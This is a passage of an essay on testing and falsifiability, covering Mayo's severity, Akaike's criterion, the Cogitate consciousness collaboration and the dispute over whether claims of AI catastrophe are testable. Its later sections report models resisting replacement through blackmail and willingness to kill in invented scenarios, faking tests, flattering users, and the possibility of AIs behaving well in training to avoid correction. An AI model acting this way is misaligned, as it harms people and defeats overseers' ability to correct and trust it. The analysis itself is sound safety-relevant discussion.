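The objection also works with less extreme numbers. Severity is not the probability that a claim is true, although in this example it equals the probability a Bayesian would calculate if she started with no idea of the temperature. Suppose instead that the engineers know from hundreds of earlier repairs that the true mean usually ends up close to 150, with a standard deviation of one degree. Bayes' theorem then puts the most probable value halfway between 150 and 152, so the probability that the true mean exceeds 151 is 0.5,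 while the severity is still 0.841. When such records exist, the Bayesian answer is more useful because it takes them into account. But it is reasonable to want a measure that leaves out the starting probability if that is only somebody's opinion.

*Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book about Mayo's approach, questions whether ordinary significance tests meet her requirement. If they do, the review finds no reason why a Bayes factor could not. For a single planned test of two hypotheses that cover all the possibilities, the two methods often lead to similar conclusions. Their conclusions differ when a researcher has selected the data or compares only two hypotheses out of many.

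Mayo does not claim that a whole theory can pass a severe test at once. The best plates from the 1919 eclipse gave a bending of 1.98 arcseconds with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the claim that starlight bends by more than Newton's 0.87 arcseconds passed with a severity very close to 1. General relativity as a whole did not pass a severe test, because the plates were unlikely to show that it was false if some similar theory was true instead.

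### Why a simpler curve may predict better

Kuhn listed simplicity and accuracy as separate virtues of a theory. In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to calculate how much simplicity helps accuracy when people fit a curve to data. The Akaike information criterion gives each type of curve the score

2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in its equation and L is the probability of the data when those numbers take the values that fit best. A lower score is better. If the errors of measurement follow a normal distribution of known size, then −2 ln L equals a constant plus S, the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the points, with each distance measured in standard deviations. So one can compare curves by S + 2k. Here are possible scores for ten measurements.

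| Curve | k | S | S + 2k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 2 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Parabola | 3 | 8.9 | 14.9 |
| Curve through every point | 10 | 0 | 20.0 |

The line has the best score although it fits worst. Each adjustable number lets the curve fit some of the random error as well as the pattern. On average, this lowers S by 1 for the old data but raises it by 1 for new measurements, which will have different errors. The penalty of 2 for each adjustable number corrects for this difference.

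Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this explains why scientists prefer simple theories. A theory with fewer adjustable numbers fits less of the random error, so scientists can prefer it without assuming that nature is simple. Forster and Sober also used the argument against Bayesians. Every straight line is also a parabola with zero curvature, so "the truth is a straight line" can never be more probable than "the truth is a parabola". If scientists sometimes do better to choose the line, the reason can't be that it is more probable. Popper had made a similar point about bold theories. Bayesians can reply that they compare the line only with parabolas that actually curve, and are free to give those a lower probability.

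The criterion covers only predictions of the same kind as the data. For example, the patchwork version of Newton's theory includes an adjustable extra motion for Mercury, which astronomers in Einstein's day measured as 45 ± 5 arcseconds a century. Newton's theory alone misses this measurement by nine standard deviations, which adds 81 to its score. The patchwork theory fits perfectly, but its adjustable number adds 2 to its score. General relativity predicts 43 with nothing to adjust, so it misses by 0.4 standard deviations and adds only 0.16. The criterion rightly ranks Einstein's theory first. Before 1915, the patchwork theory would have scored best, and it would have been a good choice for an astronomer who only wanted to predict where Mercury would be the next year. But its score would not have shown whether it could predict how starlight bends.

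These methods can give very different answers about the same coin. The fair-coin hypothesis has no adjustable parameters and misses the result by 2.4 standard deviations, so its score is 2.4² ≈ 5.8. The hypothesis with an adjustable bias scores 2. Akaike's criterion prefers lower scores, so it favours the bias, while the Bayesian who thought every bias equally likely favoured the fair coin. In Mayo's terms, the claim that heads comes up more than 50% of the time passes with a severity of 0.99, but the claim that it comes up more than 52% of the time passes with only 0.05. Someone who wants to predict the next 10,000 tosses should probably guess slightly more than 5,000 heads. Someone deciding whether to accuse the coin's owner of fraud needs to use Bayes' theorem and take into account how common biased coins are.

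### Theories that nobody has severely tested

The measures differ most over a theory that has not yet faced a severe test. Popper assigns both that theory and its opposite a degree of corroboration of zero. Zero is better than the −1 a refuted theory gets, but it gives no reason to act on one theory rather than the other. Popper can only add how testable each one is.

Mayo would say that there is no good evidence for the theory. She calls such cases BENT, for "bad evidence, no test". This doesn't mean that the theory is false. Low severity for "the mean exceeds 153" means high severity for "the mean is at most 153" only if engineers have measured the water. Without measurements, neither claim has passed a test.

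Only Bayes' theorem gives an untested theory a probability, which is whatever probability the person started with. People who must decide before a test is possible need at least a rough probability. An engineer who must choose today whether to shut down a plant can't wait for 100 measurements, and she has to choose even if she refuses to estimate the risk. But she should say whether her estimate comes from hundreds of similar repairs or from a guess.

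Popper objected that a probability hides this difference. Someone who has never seen a particular coin may say that the probability of heads on the next toss is ½. After watching it land heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, she will still say ½, so all that evidence seems to have made no difference. Bayesians reply that it has greatly changed how she will respond to further tosses. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and the first ten tosses she sees all land heads, her probability for another head should rise from 0.5 to about 0.92. If those ten heads come after the 10,000 tosses, it should rise only to 0.5005. Anyone who gives a probability for an untested theory can therefore be more informative by adding which results would change it, and by how much.

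## What happens when rivals agree on the decisive test in advance?

People who disagree about a theory can write down together, before anyone runs a test, which results would count against each of them. Psychologists call such a study an adversarial collaboration. The rivals have to decide in advance whether a failed prediction would matter and whether the measurement is good enough, which scientists usually decide after seeing the data.

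The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" in the 1980s. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), he came up with the idea while settling a theoretical dispute with his colleague and wife, Anne Treisman. The oldest example listed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) dates from 1988, when two psychologists who disagreed about the value of letting people help set their own goals designed "crucial experiments" together. Researchers have since used the method to study loss aversion, parapsychology and the risks of AI.

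A typical project goes roughly like this.

1. The rivals find a question on which their theories predict different results, and design an experiment to answer it.
2. They agree what each possible result would mean, and register this publicly.
3. People with no stake in either theory collect the data.
4. The analysts use part of the data to choose their methods, then apply those methods unchanged to the rest.
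5. Each side publishes its own interpretation alongside that of the neutral researchers.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest test of this kind concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. Researchers still take more than 20 theories seriously, and experiments have done little to reduce the number. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed over 400 of these experiments and found that he could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support, so few of them can have been severe tests in Mayo's sense.

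In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation brought together supporters of several theories to plan better experiments. Two of the theories became the subject of a project called Cogitate.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is the main developer of global neuronal workspace theory. On this theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously, but a small part enters a "workspace" that broadcasts it widely, so the person can use it to learn and make decisions. This happens suddenly, in a burst of activity that Dehaene calls ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an essential part of the workspace.

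Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features that he thinks every experience must have. For example, an experience is unified and can't be divided into independent parts. Tononi concludes that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole in ways its parts could not separately, and he defines a quantity, phi, to measure this. He and his colleagues think phi is probably highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the brain, where the neurons form dense grids.

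Nobody knows how to test the mathematics of either theory directly, so Cogitate tested what each theory's supporters say about the brain. This is a weaker test, because supporters could change those claims and keep the rest of their theory.

### What Cogitate found

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report results for 256 participants. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active but responds slowly, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but less precise about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

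Participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each facing left, right or forwards and shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked for two target pictures in each block. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task but still clearly visible. This let the researchers separate brain activity due to seeing a picture from activity due to responding to it.

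| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Result | IIT's prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex represents both the kind of picture and the way it faces | Found for the kind of picture, mostly not for the way it faces | The back of the brain represents both best | Found |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Only the first burst | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture | Found for the kind of picture, but not for the way it faces |
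| Which areas synchronize? | Prefrontal cortex briefly with areas that recognize faces or objects | Not found with the agreed measure | Those areas with early visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts | Only brief synchrony |

The missing second burst is the most serious result for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded bursts both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. Face orientation was also a problem for the theory. Electrodes at the back of the brain revealed which way a face was turned about 95% of the time, but prefrontal electrodes did no better than chance. MEG gave 35% for the prefrontal cortex, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that small difference may have come from signals leaking in from other areas.

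IIT's worst result was the absence of the lasting synchrony its supporters had predicted. They expected synchrony because they think the parts of a conscious system must keep influencing one another. This evidence is weaker, though, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the electrode data were at most about five times more probable without the predicted synchrony than with it.

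The successes are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. IIT passed the second test because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. The agreed criteria were lenient, since a theory could pass if the pattern appeared for just one feature of the picture. Several rival theories also predict lasting activity there, so IIT would probably have passed even if it were false and one of them were true. Workspace theory did better on synchrony when the researchers tried a second measure, but this was an addition to the agreed analysis, and a success found by trying another measure is less convincing. The researchers labelled it exploratory, so readers can allow for this.

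One safeguard also covered only part of the data. For the scans, the team used a third of the participants to settle its methods and reported results from the other two-thirds. It did not do this for the electrode recordings, because patients with implanted electrodes are rare. Most of the important results on timing came from those recordings.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. Following Lakatos, they treated the failures as more informative than the successes, and they invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

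### Which excuses were legitimate?

Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When a result goes against them, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they think of ways to accommodate it. At the first public presentation of the results, in New York in June 2023, Dehaene joked that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice.

Dehaene accepted that the second burst was missing, but suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the picture disappeared, so that "consciousness became decoupled from the stimulus". If participants did not consciously notice the disappearance, the workspace had nothing to update.

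This explanation is an auxiliary hypothesis, and the agreement made in advance helps to judge it. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) expected a second burst if participants consciously detected the disappearance. Dehaene was a co-author, so he had reserved this condition before the results were in. But he had also agreed to the protocol's assumption that participants would experience each picture for as long as it was on the screen, and his explanation rejects that assumption.

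By Popper's rule, the explanation is still acceptable if it makes the theory more testable, and it could. Experimenters could ask people to watch for the moment when a picture disappears. If the second burst still didn't appear, Dehaene's explanation would fail. The explanation, if true, would also make IIT's success on timing count for less, because if people stop experiencing a picture while it is still in front of them, activity that lasts until it disappears can't simply be a sign of experience.

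However, the existing data give some reason to doubt it. The prefrontal cortex did not represent the disappearing picture even when participants were checking that picture's category for targets. They may have stopped paying attention once they recognized the picture, but Ferrante and colleagues point out that a blank screen replacing a picture is a clear change in what someone sees, and that the workspace should have registered it somehow.

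IIT's supporters accepted that the results did not confirm their prediction about synchrony. Melanie Boly, one of Tononi's colleagues, said the cause might be too few electrodes in the right places. This hypothesis is reasonable. The neutral researchers also considered it possible, and denser recordings can test it. Supporters also complained that the team had included electrodes that did not meet the agreed standard of sustained activity. This was a fair complaint about procedure, but the team reported similar results when it analyzed only active electrodes.

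Another suggestion was that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than the supporters had predicted. So far, this does little to save the failed prediction, which also required the synchrony to last. The team did find synchrony at lower frequencies, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a by-product of the brain's immediate response to the picture.

Boly also overstated what the successes show. She said the results corroborated IIT's claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary. But all the participants had a working prefrontal cortex, and it responded strongly when pictures appeared. An experiment in which both areas are active can't show that one of them would be enough by itself.

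Agreeing in advance did not solve the Duhem problem, because each side could still blame something other than its theory, such as wandering attention or a shortage of electrodes. Melloni and colleagues had tried to prepare for this by marking some possible failures beforehand as inconclusive, because the methods might be to blame. This precaution is useful, but it covers only the faults people think of. The agreement did make it easier to see what each side was changing. Without a published protocol, Dehaene could have said that workspace theory had never predicted a second burst in people merely looking at pictures, and readers would have struggled to contradict him.

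*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the same two theories in non-human primates and mice, which may settle some of these questions. Tononi is a co-author, as is Lionel Naccache, who has long worked with Dehaene. IIT's supporters had suggested that recordings from animals, with more electrodes in the early visual areas, might reveal the missing synchrony. If those recordings are dense enough and still show no synchrony, IIT's supporters can no longer attribute its absence to too few electrodes.

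### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

In September 2023, three months after the presentation in New York, a large group of researchers published an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), they argued that Cogitate had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be conscious to some degree. Hakwan Lau, who defends a rival theory of consciousness, helped write the letter. The critics set out their objections in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

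The critics were right that Cogitate did not test IIT's central claims. The protocol describes the importance of the back of the brain as an "auxiliary prediction" of the theory. If that prediction had failed, Tononi could have kept phi and looked for its maximum elsewhere. Dehaene complained that the experiment had not tested IIT's mathematical core, but he and other supporters of workspace theory could likewise keep the idea of a broadcast and move the workspace out of the prefrontal cortex. Both theories have a hard core surrounded by claims about anatomy that their supporters can change, which Lakatos thought was normal in science.

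Implying something hard to believe about plants doesn't make a theory pseudoscientific either. How supporters treat the evidence matters more, and the record of IIT's supporters is mixed. They named a result that would count against the theory, let other people look for it, and admitted in print that the prediction had failed. But they also described the overall outcome as a success for their theory. Overstating a success is a common fault among scientists, and the critics would have done better to criticize that claim than to call the whole theory pseudoscience.

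According to Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who helped start the project and is sympathetic to IIT, thinks Cogitate's results prompted the letter, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth sees it as a sign of a field at a crossroads. Seth called the letter an attempted "scientific excommunication".

The later paper *Beyond Cortical Signatures* draws a different lesson from Cogitate: the more serious problem is with the measurements. Some of Lau's preferred theories also predict that the prefrontal cortex represents what people see, so the same recordings bear on them too. When several theories predict the same result, failing to find it can count against all of them, but finding it can't show which of them is right.

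### Do the participants think it is worth the trouble?

Isch and colleagues asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations what they thought of them. They contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered a survey or gave an interview. Most had been adversaries, and three had been arbiters, neutral people who settle disputes and keep the work moving.

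Most participants found these projects harder than ordinary research, mainly because they had to argue at length about methods before starting. When asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. A majority thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of those would want the right partner or question.

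Respondents were less clear about whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side, while five people complained that their adversary had not moved far enough. The results probably did favour the other side in some cases. Some respondents may have interpreted the evidence in their own favour, and people whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer.

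The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had started a project and abandoned it replied. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts of how their beliefs had changed, and two of the researchers, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, had already argued in print that the method would improve the behavioural sciences. Still, some of the participants' advice is plausible whatever the sample, such as using a trusted arbiter and making written agreements before the work starts. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, so she could not favour either side.

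Rivals sometimes end up closer together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of a crowd. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate a group's share more when that group is also a minority where they live. The researchers used language models to extract each side's claims, identify the main disagreements and suggest experiments, which people then refined. In two preregistered experiments, people overestimated more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

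Mellers and colleagues did not compare this collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so the language models may have had little to do with the agreement. The question itself probably helped, because the camps were arguing about whether one effect exists, which an experiment can measure fairly directly. Dehaene and Tononi disagree about what consciousness is, and even if they agree on a result, each can change many assumptions before he has to give up his theory.

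## Are claims about catastrophe from AI open to refutation?

Critics of the prediction that advanced AI will kill everyone complain that the people who make it have offered nothing to test. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called their position "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He said the only answer he usually got was that nobody can prove it won't happen.

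Andreessen's main claim is no easier to test. He wrote that AI doesn't want anything and has no goals, because it is not alive. If being alive is part of what he means by having a goal, nothing a machine does could prove him wrong, just as no lump of metal could refute Cornelius's statement about the melting point of lead. Todd's *Why AI won't do what we want by default* gives "goal" a meaning that people can check. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make it more likely to win. In that sense of "goal", Andreessen's claim is testable, and chess programs have already refuted it.

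Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge in more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their paper replies to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The dispute has practical consequences because MIRI announced in 2024 that it wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

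### The book's argument and the charge against it

A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. The book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to want things. As Lawfare explains, Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" for behaviour like that of a chess program, which sets traps and defends its queen because this helps it to win.
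2. Developers can't predict what the AI will want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and they ended up craving ice cream and inventing birth control. AI developers use gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its performance, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce equally surprising preferences.
3. An AI more powerful than humanity will act on those preferences and kill everyone as a side effect.
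4. Developers can test their safety methods only before an AI is that powerful, but the methods have to work afterwards, on the first try.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this last difficulty the gap between "before" and "after", and they consider it the greatest one.

Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence itself. But they call a theory about how neural networks learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for superintelligences that don't exist yet. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or how easily developers would get such capable programs to behave in a friendly way. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each surprise by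 saying that their theory had allowed for it.

The essay also makes a second complaint that is hard to reconcile with this one. Millions of people use AI every day, and Barnett and colleagues point out that these users rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, although the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. If the theory does predict them, their absence is evidence against it, so the theory is testable. Laudan had noticed the same tension in the case against creationism. The two complaints are compatible only if the book's argument has two versions, a natural one that experience contradicts and a cautious one that makes no predictions about existing systems. In that case, the critics need to show that Yudkowsky and Soares retreat to the cautious version when challenged.

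### Which of these claims could an observation refute?

People on both sides make claims of several logical forms, and the form affects what could count against them.

| Claim | What would refute it | Could anyone test it without risking the catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some future AI will cause a catastrophe | Nothing, because there is always more future | No |
| Some AI will cause a catastrophe before 2040 | Reaching 2040 without one | Only by waiting |
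| Any superintelligence trained by present methods will kill everyone | One such superintelligence, with people still alive long afterwards | No |
| No AI will ever cause a catastrophe | A catastrophe | No |
| A system that developers have made safe by iteration will stay safe as it becomes more capable | One such system that becomes dangerous | Yes for weak systems, no for superintelligence |
| Developers will eventually find a way to make AI safe | Nothing short of disaster, because the next attempt may work | No |

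"Some future AI will cause a catastrophe" has the same logical form as "somewhere, some day, there is a white raven", and no number of safe years could refute it. Its denial, "no AI will ever cause a catastrophe", is falsifiable. This gives the optimist no advantage, because one of the two claims must be true and we can't tell which from their form.

The book's thesis is a general claim about every superintelligence built in a certain way, so it is not of the white-raven kind. It rules out a world that contains both such a machine and survivors, which makes it falsifiable by Popper's definition. It is also bold, since it says that everyone will die and not merely that something may go wrong. But testing it requires building the machine, and if the thesis is true, nobody will be left to record the result.

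Even a peaceful superintelligence would not settle the question at once. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that it was waiting for a better opportunity, that it was not really a superintelligence, or that its makers had not used anything like present techniques. Any of these replies might be correct. But the thesis would rule out more if its defenders specified in advance how long they would wait, which abilities make a system superintelligent, and which changes in training would count as a new technique.

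Barnett and colleagues favour iteration, in which developers release a system, observe what goes wrong and correct it in the next version. Cars and aeroplanes became safer this way, and they argue that OpenAI's models did too, becoming much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They reject the sharp line between "before" and "after", and expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage when people can still notice problems and correct them. They see Microsoft as being in a similar position, since it is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world.

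Defenders of the book answer that however gradually AI systems improve, there will be a first time when one of them could disempower humanity, and its developers will have tested it only in situations where it could not. Corrections made at the middle stage help only if they still work at that point. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can improve the behaviour of systems too weak to do great harm. But it hardly tests whether they can do the same with superintelligence, because the record would probably look much the same if they could not.

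### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky usually answers the demand for earlier predictions by saying that end points can be easier to predict than what happens on the way. A weak chess player playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is a more exact example. Someone who guesses in which minute the atom will decay can do no better than choose the first, and has only a ½ chance of being right. But the probability that the atom is still there after an hour is

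(½)⁶⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹,

or about one in a billion billion.

We can be sure of an outcome while knowing little about its timing. But theories that confidently predict a distant outcome usually also predict something distinctive about the time before it, even if they don't cover most of the details people ask about. Physicists are confident that a radioactive atom will eventually decay because they have tested the law of decay, which makes many earlier predictions. Out of a million atoms with a half-life of one minute, for example, about half should be left after one minute and a quarter after two. Confidence that the chess engine Stockfish will win is based on its record of thousands of games and the knowledge that it is playing to win. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but she can say where it will be next Tuesday.

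The Stockfish example also assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that a superintelligence will be a single opponent with goals that conflict with ours. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may stop doing so entirely once it is smarter. That is a reason to doubt that good behaviour will last, but near-certainty that everyone will die requires evidence for the other steps in the argument as well.

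Another reply is that testing always compares two theories. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist both expect AI systems to stay useful and mostly polite until one system is powerful enough to take over. Then nothing that happens before that point, including the friendliness of chatbots, can favour either view, and the optimist's theory is as untested as the pessimist's. All the evidence so far would have a likelihood ratio of 1. This doesn't make the two theories equally falsifiable in Popper's sense, which depends on what each rules out, but it is a fair answer to anyone who counts the lack of a test against only one side.

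The argument also limits how confident the pessimist can be. If the evidence so far favours neither view, anyone who is 95% sure of disaster was 95% sure before seeing it, and has to defend that figure by argument alone. Barnett and colleagues think the book's arguments are too weak to justify that confidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also argues that they are too weak, because an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and the book offers thought experiments instead of evidence.

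Yudkowsky and Soares do in fact treat present systems as evidence, and this has a consequence that people on both sides tend to overlook. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the book's theory a probability of 0.5, and thinks that alarming behaviour in today's models has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it is false. The overall probability of such behaviour is then 0.75. Seeing it should raise her confidence in the theory to

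0.45/0.75 = 0.6,

and not seeing it should have lowered her confidence to

0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

Evidence can't raise someone's confidence in a theory unless its absence would have lowered it. Anyone who cites the misbehaviour of today's models in support of the theory of AI catastrophe has therefore admitted that better behaviour would have counted against it. In this example, better behaviour would have lowered confidence by more than the misbehaviour raises it.

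Another reply is that an untestable claim may still be true, and that people can have good reasons other than observations to believe it. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour should appear only in very capable systems. People can already work out how an AI might behave well in training to avoid correction, even if no present model could do it, and the reader thought this was reason enough for concern about future models. That seems right, but showing that such behaviour is possible doesn't show that it is almost certain.

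### Alien drives, human drives or easy to make nice?

The book's online appendix, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six cases of misbehaviour.

- An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
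- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and in some cases psychosis or suicide.

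Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts. On this theory, training leaves models with strange goals that coincide with helpfulness only under ordinary conditions. They contrast it with a view they attribute to AI companies, that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They think the cases better fit a "human drives" theory, on which models have picked up human motives, both good and bad.

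The numbers in the next table are invented to show how such a comparison works. Each is the probability that, if the hypothesis were true, at least one leading model would have behaved this way by the end of 2025. The last row comes from a separate list in the appendix.

| Behaviour | Alien drives | Human drives | Easy to make nice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail or killing in an invented scenario | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
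| Cheating on programming tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Praising Hitler | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Flattering users and feeding their delusions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Strange gibberish when models talk to each other, and bad prose that only other models admire | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column treats the rows as independent. They are not, since the same training may cause several of these faults, so the products exaggerate the differences. The first four rows, which cover the six cases, favour human drives over alien drives by about 2 to 1. With the fifth row included, the products favour alien drives by about 3 to 1. "Easy to make nice" does worst with or without the fifth row. Barnett and colleagues discuss the six cases but not the gibberish or the prose, so they chose the evidence that best suits their view, although Yudkowsky and Soares had put those cases first.

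A more serious problem with the list is that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the six cases because they were bad, like the inspector who measures twenty outlets and reports the hottest. With millions of users and many researchers looking for failures, somebody was likely to find a shocking example even if the models were mostly benign. Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that such behaviour is rare. Strong evidence for one hypothesis over the other would have to be a rate, measured in situations that both sides had accepted beforehand.

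Cheating also does little to support the book's theory, because rival theories predicted it too. Another forum reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed to a 1998 paper in which a program was learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Researchers who knew of such cases did not need a theory of alien drives to expect that language models would exploit badly designed rewards.

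### What the blackmail tests showed

The blackmail result attracted the most attention, and people have drawn very different conclusions from it. Zvi, in *Claude 4 You*, calls it a warning sign, even though the scenario was carefully constructed so that Opus faced replacement, had material for blackmail and had no other options. In its published assessment of the model, which Belshaw quotes in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, Anthropic mentions concerning behaviour but finds no "coherent misaligned tendencies" and no major new risk.

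Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". This doesn't make the result false, but a scenario designed to produce a striking failure is a poor test of how common such failures are. It would probably produce one whether a model had alien drives, had human drives or was only continuing the story in the direction it seemed to be heading.

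A better test came in 2026. According to *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in up to 96% of cases in one scenario. Anthropic traced this to stories about evil AI in the training data and corrected it with a technique it now uses routinely. If models learn their motives from human writing, changing their training should change their behavior, and by this account it did. The alien-drives theory did not obviously predict that. But the account is second-hand, and a model may stop blackmailing people in a familiar scenario because it has learned to recognize the scenario. Tests on new scenarios that don't resemble the stories could distinguish between these explanations.

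In 2025 Anthropic also said, in a passage Willison quotes, that it knew of no case of this kind of misbehaviour in real use. Even a real case might not settle the dispute. If AI agents broke into a company's computers to find out how an evaluation was scoring them, Barnett and colleagues could say the agents had a very human motive for cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that no human candidate would break into a company to find out how an exam is marked.

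### How each side explains awkward evidence

Either side can easily explain such cases because neither hypothesis rules out much. Almost any misbehaviour has a human precedent that could explain it, much as Adler could explain both the man who drowned a child and the man who tried to save one. The hypothesis of alien drives is no more specific. The appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the factors behind a chatbot's behaviour are probably too peculiar and complicated for anyone to guess. A theory on which the goals can't be guessed is compatible with nearly any behaviour except reliable kindness under pressure.

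Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its underlying character, because its developers trained it to sound friendly, but that its lapses reveal that character. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by this reasoning, someone who brings home-made cookies to the office may be plotting to poison everyone.

The book's defenders are partly right. Training pushes models towards friendly answers, so they would probably give them whatever their drives were, and a lapse despite the training is more informative. The colleague's cookies are better evidence, because nobody trained the colleague to hand them out and we already know a good deal about what other people are like. But the appendix adds that lessons from present models may not apply to superintelligence at all, for example because an AI may rewrite itself. If so, the six lapses are no better evidence about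 superintelligence than the friendliness is, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't use that possibility to dismiss only the evidence against their view.

Their critics can also explain away evidence against their own view. When a model misbehaves in ordinary use, they call the behaviour human and rare. When it misbehaves after someone has "jailbroken" it, by finding an odd input that makes it ignore its rules, they say that a superintelligence won't encounter many such inputs. When developers repair a fault, the critics count the repair as a success for iteration, but they don't say how many new faults would count as a failure. Defenders of the book also complain that many sceptics first denied that human-level AI was coming, then accepted that it was but denied that it would be deadly, without treating their first mistake as a reason to doubt their own judgment.

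Both sides also argue a good deal about whether AIs will have alien or human drives, but evidence either way may neither prove nor refute the book's thesis. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks that relying on AIs with alien drives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, but he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. One forum reader pointed out that a superintelligent human could be disastrous too, because people's preferences also conflict.

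### Claims that people can test now

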